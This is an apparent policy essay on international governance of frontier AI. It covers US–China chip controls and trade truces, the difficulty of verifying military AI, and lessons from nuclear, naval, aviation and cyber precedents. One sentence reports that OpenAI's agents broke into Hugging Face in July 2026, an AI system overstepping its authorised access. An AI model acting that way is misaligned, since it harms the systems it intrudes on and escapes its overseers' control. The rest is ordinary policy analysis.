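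Regulators also have far less money than the companies they oversee. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while analysts expected the largest cloud and data-centre companies to invest $527 billion in 2026. Agencies often have to rely on what developers tell them. If governments cannot determine for themselves what a model can do, they will struggle to agree whether another country has broken a rule.

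Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, makes a similar argument in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. Leicht thinks the United States wants little from other countries on AI regulation, though it wants their help with matters such as manufacturing and export controls. A Chinese proposal would make Washington suspicious of anyone who supported it, and one from a smaller country might look like an attempt to slow the leaders so that others could catch up.

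Leicht adds that governments disagree about how important AI will be, and that they change their minds faster than diplomats can write a treaty. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law on product safety. When AI became politically important, heads of government reopened bargains that officials had already made, and the law nearly failed. Negotiators who start with deepfakes and copyright could find a few years later that their leaders care only about jobs or weapons.

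Both works conclude that serious rules will probably follow a shock. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, after which states took only five months to adopt conventions on reporting accidents and helping one another, despite the Cold War. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter international standards for banks. A crisis draws attention to a problem and weakens those who usually block action, but only briefly. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft agreements in advance, give their AI institutes emergency powers and develop ways to shut down dangerous models.

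Leicht also expects leaders to make narrow agreements in a hurry, and offers two precedents. In 1922, the main naval powers limited their battleships, but only after Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for a larger fleet. In 2015, rival powers including the United States, China and Russia agreed with Iran to restrict its nuclear programme. That deal worked for a time because it dealt with one danger in one country, but the United States left it in 2018.

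These examples come mostly from crises that led to agreement, so they cannot show how often a crisis does so. They also differ from a likely AI crisis in how clear the cause was. Chernobyl was a Soviet accident on Soviet territory, so Western governments did not have to wonder whether someone had attacked them. Covid-19 is a more worrying precedent, because arguments about its origin damaged relations between China and other countries. An AI disaster with an uncertain cause could similarly lead each side to blame the other, and then to tighten its own controls instead of sharing them.

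The events of 2026 partly support the theory. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and two months later Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel. But Bessent had already announced the protocol on terrorists in May, so the two governments did not need a disaster to start talking. Chan suggests another reason for the talks, which is that Trump believes the United States is ahead and so has more freedom to approve them. If so, a sudden Chinese advance could make Washington less willing to cooperate just as the danger of a race increased.

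### The difficulty of checking

Even governments that wanted to limit military AI would have trouble checking compliance. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explain why nuclear inspections are a poor model. Nuclear technology is used in only a small part of the economy, and an inspector at a power station learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. But an AI inspection could reveal algorithms, training data and deployment plans that matter to many industries and weapons.

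Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement is worth 15 to each of two governments if nobody cheats, and that only thorough inspections can deter cheating. If the inspections expose nuclear secrets worth 2 to each government, each still gains 13 by joining. If they expose AI secrets worth 30, each loses 15 by joining, even though each wants the other to show restraint.

AI could also make ordinary weapons harder to identify. Warships look different from other vessels because their crews need cabins, kitchens and life-support systems. Vaynman and Volpe describe a civilian cargo ship with AI navigation that a navy could fit with missiles and send out without a crew. Software for farm drones might be ready for the battlefield within hours.

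They do not think this is inevitable, because governments have sometimes made weapons easier to recognise, even by accident. Long-range missiles and space rockets had similar launch sites in the 1960s. The superpowers then put their missiles in underground silos to protect them, while space agencies kept launching from above ground. Governments could likewise require military AI to run on special chips or separate networks, to carry a digital watermark, or to explain its decisions in a form people can check.

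Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to enforce such standards through a cartel. Members would audit one another and supply military AI only to countries that followed the rules. They model this on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports and refuse sensitive technology to countries without safeguards. Companies might join because governments are valuable customers. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because being left outside it could have cost them $600 million a year in sales.

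A watermark can show that a system is military, but a system without one is not necessarily civilian. A government that wanted to hide a weapon would leave the mark off, and other members could find out only by inspecting civilian systems, which brings back the original problem. Vaynman and Volpe reply that common standards would make hiding harder and more expensive, as nuclear safeguards did for Iran. This would help against a large programme that needed many suppliers, but probably less against a change in software.

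They also set conditions that AI may no longer meet. The cartel can work only if a secret lead would be short and would not give anyone a decisive advantage. In 2025, they expected commercial developers to publicize their breakthroughs quickly. A year later, Anthropic withheld much of the evidence of its faster progress, which makes that assumption less reliable. The cartel would also deal mainly with AI in weapons, so it would not limit how fast laboratories build more capable models.

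Governments could instead count chips and monitor the electricity that data centres use, which would reveal less than reading a model's code. This might be enough to enforce a limit on the size of training runs, but not to tell what a finished model is for. Leicht accepts that researchers have made real progress on the technical side of verification, but thinks the greater obstacle is that suspicious governments would have to trust the method with their most valuable secrets.

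### Can governance itself cause instability?

Chip controls have repeatedly led China to retaliate. In December 2024, the United States tightened its controls, and a day later China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these minerals in chips and weapons. In the autumn of 2025, the United States extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China then announced sweeping controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. The two governments suspended most of these measures within weeks.

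Controls on chips can also create a motive for a preventive attack. If Chinese leaders think the lack of chips will leave their country permanently weaker, they may see less reason to delay an attack. No public evidence shows that they have considered force for this reason. Even if American officials mean only to slow China's armed forces, Chinese leaders may see the controls as a plan to hold back the whole country.

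In defence of the controls, Bessent says the United States wants to "de-risk" its economic relationship with China without cutting it off. Defenders also argue that a slower Chinese programme might give everyone more time for safety research and could calm an American government afraid of being overtaken. They add that controls give Washington something to trade. Trump has suggested that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist.

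The controls may be losing their bargaining value, however. Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they are allowed to buy, which Bessent attributes to China's effort to build its own. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. If he is right, the controls will remain somewhat effective for years. But each new restriction also gives China another reason to stop relying on American suppliers.

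Inspections can cause trouble when a government uses them to spy. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the government's communications. Newspapers revealed this in January 1999, and Iraq never let that inspection body return. Chinese and American officials could reasonably fear similar spying if they let each other's inspectors into their AI laboratories.

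Careful design can reduce this risk. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country cover equipment or restrict access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, as long as it tries to answer the inspectors' questions in another way. For AI, two governments could agree on a testing method, each test its own companies' models, and exchange only the results. This would protect more secrets but make cheating easier.

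Agreements among the current leaders can also make other countries resentful. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and it shut India out of most nuclear trade until 2008. India complained of discrimination throughout and built a nuclear arsenal anyway. An AI cartel would divide countries into two tiers from the start, and existing companies could use its rules to keep out competitors. If the cartel excluded China, Beijing would probably see it as another form of containment.

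Vaynman and Volpe answer that a few states with similar interests can agree on rules and enforce them much more easily than all 193 UN members can. The UN's Geneva talks are open to every country but have produced no limits. A small group could set rules for its own members, then admit any country that met them, as international financial bodies have done. This would still favour the leading states, but the chance to join would give others a reason to comply.

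### Which steps have changed the level of tension?

The trade truce and the leaders' meetings improved relations more clearly than any rule on AI did. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The improved relations helped contain the dispute over the November chip rule. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but the Shenzhen meeting went ahead, and Xi said the two countries should prevent disagreements from escalating. An economist quoted by The Straits Times thinks Beijing sees Trump as its best protection against officials in Washington who want stricter controls.

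| Step | Effect on tension so far | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| American chip controls | Raised it | China retaliated in 2024 and 2025 and threatened to do so again in 2026 |
| Trade truce and leaders' meetings | Lowered it | Both sides suspended export controls and kept talking |
| UN panel and Geneva Dialogue | Little visible effect | They inform governments but limit nobody |
| US–China incident channel | Too early to judge | Its value depends on the details and on its use in a real incident |
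| Promise of human involvement in military decisions | Cannot be judged | Neither side can check the other |
| China's draft export controls | Too early to judge | They are only a proposal |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | Too early to judge | Diplomats have until 2028 to write a text |

A truce that depends on two leaders may not last. Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but he has about two years left in office. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If it expires and China answers the November rule with new limits on minerals, chip controls will have set off another round of retaliation despite the hotline and the friendly statements in Shenzhen.

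## Which lessons from other domains carry over to AI?

People who propose rules for AI usually point to a precedent, such as nuclear plant inspections or aircraft safety standards. The table below compares frontier AI with the earlier cases. Its entries are rough judgements, because each domain includes very different activities.

| Domain | Who acts | Host or responsible state | Does the activity have a location? | How easily can others verify it? | How far does harm spread? | Pace of change | Leading states' gain from the gap |
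|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly governed territory | Armed groups, pirates | Usually weak, sometimes a capable sponsor | Yes | Camps fairly easily, plots hardly | Mostly to neighbours | Slow | Usually small |
| Sea | Fishing fleets, navies, mining companies | Mostly strong | Yes | Easily near coasts | Regionally | Slow | Large for some fishing and naval powers |
| Airspace | Airlines, air forces | Mostly strong | Yes, though it moves | Usually easily | Along flight routes | Fast at first | Small after 1918 |
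| Antarctica | Governments, scientists | Strong claimants, no agreed owner | Yes | Easily, by inspection | Barely | Slow | Small |
| Outer space | Governments, companies | Strong | In orbit | Tests easily, capabilities hardly | To all satellite users | Fast in recent years | Large for anti-satellite weapons |
| Nuclear weapons | Governments | Mostly strong | Yes | Fairly easily since satellites | Worldwide | Years | Very large |
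| Biological weapons | Government laboratories | Mostly strong | Yes, but easy to hide | Hardly | Potentially worldwide | Years | Small for nuclear powers |
| Cyber attacks | Spies, criminals | Strong and weak | Barely | Hardly in advance | Worldwide within hours | Months | Large |
| Frontier AI | Private companies, increasingly with governments | Very strong | Training yes, copied models no | Chips fairly easily, uses hardly | Worldwide | Months | Very large |

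Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, note that each of AI's dangerous qualities has appeared in earlier technologies, but rarely all of them together. A lesson based on one shared quality can therefore mislead. For example, cyber attacks suggest that states will tolerate a lot of harm from software, while the Cuban missile crisis suggests that they will risk war over a shift in power.

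### Strong states that choose not to regulate

The biggest difference between AI and the original "ungoverned spaces" is the host government. Pirates and terrorists found havens where the government was on their side or had lost control, as in Somalia, where no government could have closed a pirate anchorage just by ordering it. Companies build frontier AI under two of the world's most capable governments, and each could regulate its developers much more strictly than it does. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to two new models, and the company switched them off for everyone.

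Arsenault and Bacon classified terrorist havens by whether the host government had the will and the means to act. In terms of means, the United States has the authority to act on AI but knows less than it would need to, since even METR could not measure Anthropic's progress precisely from the inside. Its will to act is selective, because it moved quickly against foreign access but leaves safety testing voluntary.

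China has at least as much authority over its companies and uses it more freely, though mainly to control what chatbots tell the public. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that Chinese officials had already relaxed some rules because they feared holding back innovation. Both governments want their developers to succeed, and harm to foreigners would usually be a side effect, so their motives differ from those of a state that sponsors terrorism.

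Smaller hosts are harder to classify. The EU has binding law and some will to enforce it, but most leading developers are elsewhere. A country such as Malaysia can police a data centre but may have few people who can test a frontier model, so a developer that trained one there could easily mislead the authorities. Such a country is the closest AI equivalent of a host that is willing to act but unable to. Training and equipment would help it, as they can help a weak state fight terrorists.

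They would do little for the United States or China, which already have the means to regulate. Even if an AI disaster were grave enough to count as an armed attack, no government could safely use force against either country under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, because both have nuclear weapons. Both can also veto any Security Council resolution against them. Other states can only give them reasons to change their policies. International pressure helped change policies in Libya and Sudan, but those countries had small economies. Sanctions on the United States or China would badly hurt the countries that imposed them.

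Outside intervention caused much of the violence that followed state failure, and nuclear weapons help deter such intervention when an AI company's host country has them. A strong host can also investigate an accident, compensate victims and answer a rival's call during a crisis. But if a company moved a dangerous project to a country without nuclear weapons, a great power could bomb the data centre at much lower risk.

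### Cyber, nuclear weapons and aviation

Cyber attacks resemble AI most closely in their secrecy and in the role of private companies. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that counting shells does not make them less explosive, whereas a cyber weapon loses most of its value once the target knows about it. AI is somewhere in between, because a powerful model still works after a rival learns that it exists, but details of how a company trained it could help the rival catch up. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, while a hacker may need only a laptop, so governments should find it easier to monitor AI development than cyber weapons. The Carnegie Endowment treats cyberspace as a warning that disagreement among major powers can leave global rules badly fragmented.

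The stakes of AI are most like those of nuclear weapons. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Many discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but most of these also stress the differences between the two technologies. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and no event like Hiroshima has convinced governments of the danger. Controlling chips is an imperfect substitute for controlling uranium because chips are not radioactive and so are harder to detect. Chip controls also do much less to stop a model from spreading once its developer has published the weights. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) also compares the possible consequences of the two technologies but predicts that AI will spread much faster.

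Hatz still defends comparing AI to nuclear weapons, partly because it is useful to learn which policies worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI. One of the reviewed works, by Boudreaux and colleagues, also draws a political lesson. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. China would probably see an AI agreement that froze an American lead the way the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

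Aviation and shipping show how countries can enforce common safety standards without a world government, by refusing entry to aircraft and ships that fall short. But these standards are partly a solution to a coordination problem, in which everyone gains from following the same rule and nobody gains much by breaking it. An airline that ignored the agreed altitudes would endanger its own passengers. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* traces such agreements to the International Telegraph Union of 1865, which states founded because messages had to cross borders. The same approach could work for reporting AI incidents or standardizing model tests. It is much less suited to limiting capabilities, because a developer or army might gain a great deal by breaking the limit. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect such civilian standards to do nothing to stop a military AI race.

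*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests choosing the precedent according to the kind of AI. A nuclear-style system might suit dangerous AI that takes large resources and physical equipment to build and use. Dangerous AI that is easily accessible might need rules like those for genetic engineering. However, a model of the first kind can become easily accessible once its weights are public.

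The best-known precedent in genetic engineering is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists who had paused some experiments agreed on safety measures for combining DNA from different organisms. Emery-Xu and colleagues think such self-regulation works when experts agree and neither profit nor national security outweighs disapproval from their peers. Frontier AI meets neither condition. A later conference at Asilomar produced principles for AI but no concrete measures to contain its risks.

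### Have major powers given up weapons they needed?

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare several ways for states to govern military AI. In a non-proliferation club, a few powers would keep the technology and agree on how to use it, while other countries would go without it in return for a share of the benefits. Verifiable limits would also restrict what the great powers could develop. An international monopoly would put the most advanced work in a single body, as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan proposed for nuclear energy.

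They consider the club the most feasible because it has the strongest precedent and demands the least from the powerful. The tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first. But a club makes the world safe only if its members eventually have little to gain from racing each other. This was partly true of nuclear weapons, because extra warheads added little once each superpower could retaliate. It may not be true of AI if each better model brings a further advantage.

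For verifiable limits, they found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They reject three apparent exceptions:

- **Biological Weapons Convention:** British analysts thought germ weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of nuclear ones.
- **Outer Space Treaty:** It restricted the deployment of weapons, not their development, and few people thought the banned weapons would be useful.
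- **Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty:** The defences it limited would not have changed the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew in 2002, when they had begun to look workable.

Their appendix lists about forty arms control treaties since 1868, and some that they do not discuss in detail fit the finding less well. The strongest counterexample is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Battleships were the main measure of naval power, and the United States, Britain and Japan cancelled ships that they had already begun to build. They had no ready substitute for battleships but did not need one, because each kept a fleet in an agreed ratio to the others. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the treaty as relevant to AI because it set numerical limits on ships that did not yet exist. Its success did not last, though. Navies competed in building heavy cruisers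 instead, some members broke the rules or their spirit, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and to let inspectors watch. Missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft could hit many of the same targets, so the treaty supports the finding about substitutes. It also shows that great powers sometimes accept intrusive inspections, as does the Chemical Weapons Convention. The nuclear test ban is a more ambiguous case. All five original nuclear powers had stopped explosive tests by 1996, which made new designs harder to develop, but they already had working designs.

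Countries have also held back from developing some technologies when no treaty required it. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that states delayed, abandoned or never built, even when many people thought them inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though many still need proper study. In some of them, states probably held back only because the project was too expensive or something else worked better. The United States, for example, gave up a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, when long-range ballistic missiles could do the job.

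The term "ready substitute" is so loose that almost any counterexample to the finding can be dismissed, since some other weapon usually did a similar job. The term also leaves open whether AI has a substitute. If Fearon is right that nuclear arsenals will continue to deter invasion, Washington and Beijing already have a substitute for AI in their most important military need, but they have none for its economic benefits, which are far greater than those of battleships or anthrax.

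Some arms control efforts may also have failed because states had no acceptable way to check compliance. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 weapon technologies and divided some of them into periods, which gave 29 cases. Five cases fell into a "dead zone", where inspections would have to be thorough but would expose too many other secrets. They place AI in this zone too. States reached an agreement in only one of the five cases, on biological weapons, and it included no verification. They reached some agreement in 21 of the other 24. However, victors forced a few of those agreements on defeated countries, and the count does not measure whether states complied.

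The failure to ban anti-satellite weapons supports this explanation. The superpowers held three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which they feared could attack satellites, and American officials worried that inspections would reveal military secrets. If verification is the main obstacle, better verification technology could make an AI agreement possible. It would not be enough if Emery-Xu and colleagues are right that major powers refuse to limit any weapon they cannot replace.

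A limit on AI would also lose its effect faster than a limit on ships. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restricting the computing power used in training, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability each year. After 14 years, the lifespan of the naval treaty, a fixed limit would allow the equivalent of about 16,000 times as much computing power as at the start (2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384). Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, but diplomacy is slow. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force.

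### The limits of historical analogy

There are few cases to learn from. If serious crises had followed in four of eight comparable domains without rules, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying crisis rate would run from about 16 to 84 percent, even if the eight cases were independent. The real cases are not independent, because the United States and the Soviet Union shaped several of them during the same rivalry.

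People also remember cases that went badly more than quiet ones. Suppose 100 new technologies lacked international rules and ten of them led to a crisis. If historians wrote about nine of the ten crises and only nine of the 90 quiet cases, a reader would conclude that half of such technologies lead to crises, when the true figure is 10 percent. Lists of successful restraint have the opposite bias.

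The record may be wrong as well as selective. In 1988, someone reviewing the Biological Weapons Convention could easily have counted it as a success, because the first senior defector had not yet revealed the secret Soviet weapons programme. Any secret AI programmes today would distort the evidence in the same way.

States tend to sign agreements when they have to give up little to comply, often after a conflict has eased, as they did with privateering and fishing limits. A treaty that worked under those conditions might fail between the United States and China, which are still competing hard.

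Nobody can test what would have happened without a particular treaty, or if a failed proposal had been adopted. The Baruch Plan might have prevented the nuclear arms race, or the Soviet Union might have joined and cheated. Hatz reports similar warnings from scholars who use nuclear history themselves. Toby Ord, for example, notes that there are no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they are reasoning from one case.

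History therefore helps show how missing rules can lead to war, but it is a poor guide to how often they do. The Cod Wars show that allies can use force against each other over an unsettled fishing limit, and Biopreparat shows that a ban without inspectors can hide a huge weapons programme. Whether similar things would happen with AI depends on whether the conditions behind these cases are present.

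### Which premises survive

Actors in an ungoverned domain can harm outsiders, and this is also true of AI. A model can cause damage anywhere with an internet connection, so distance protects potential victims even less than it did from pirates or terrorists. It is less certain how much of the harm better rules would prevent, since spies and criminals would try to evade them.

The premise that nobody answers for the harm applies only partly to frontier AI developers. Their victims can usually identify a company with money, in a country with courts, as California did when it sued OpenAI. But if the host government protects its developer, victims have no higher authority to appeal to. The premise applies more fully to open-weight models, because their misuse is hard to trace.

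Injured states act alone, but in AI disputes so far they have used bans, warnings and trade measures. A state can raid a host that cannot control its own territory, but it has no safe equivalent against the United States or China, except perhaps covert sabotage.

When the trouble starts with harm, the weakest premise is that such responses bring states into conflict. These responses have worsened relations, but no AI incident has yet produced a military crisis. The nuclear precedent better supports the other route, in which a government fears what a rival is building.

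The premise that states foresee the danger and seek rules is not true in general. American and Chinese leaders have acknowledged serious risks from AI, yet most of their binding international measures restrict other countries' developers. It is still plausible that powerful states seek rules once they expect to lose more than they gain from having none. If so, the United States and China would agree first on risks that threaten both and give neither an advantage, such as terrorists' use of AI, and much later, if at all, on the pace of their own development.

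The assumption in the original literature on failed states that stronger government is the cure also fails for AI. The governments that matter most are already strong, and closer control over their developers could make a rival more suspicious unless it could see the purpose of that control.
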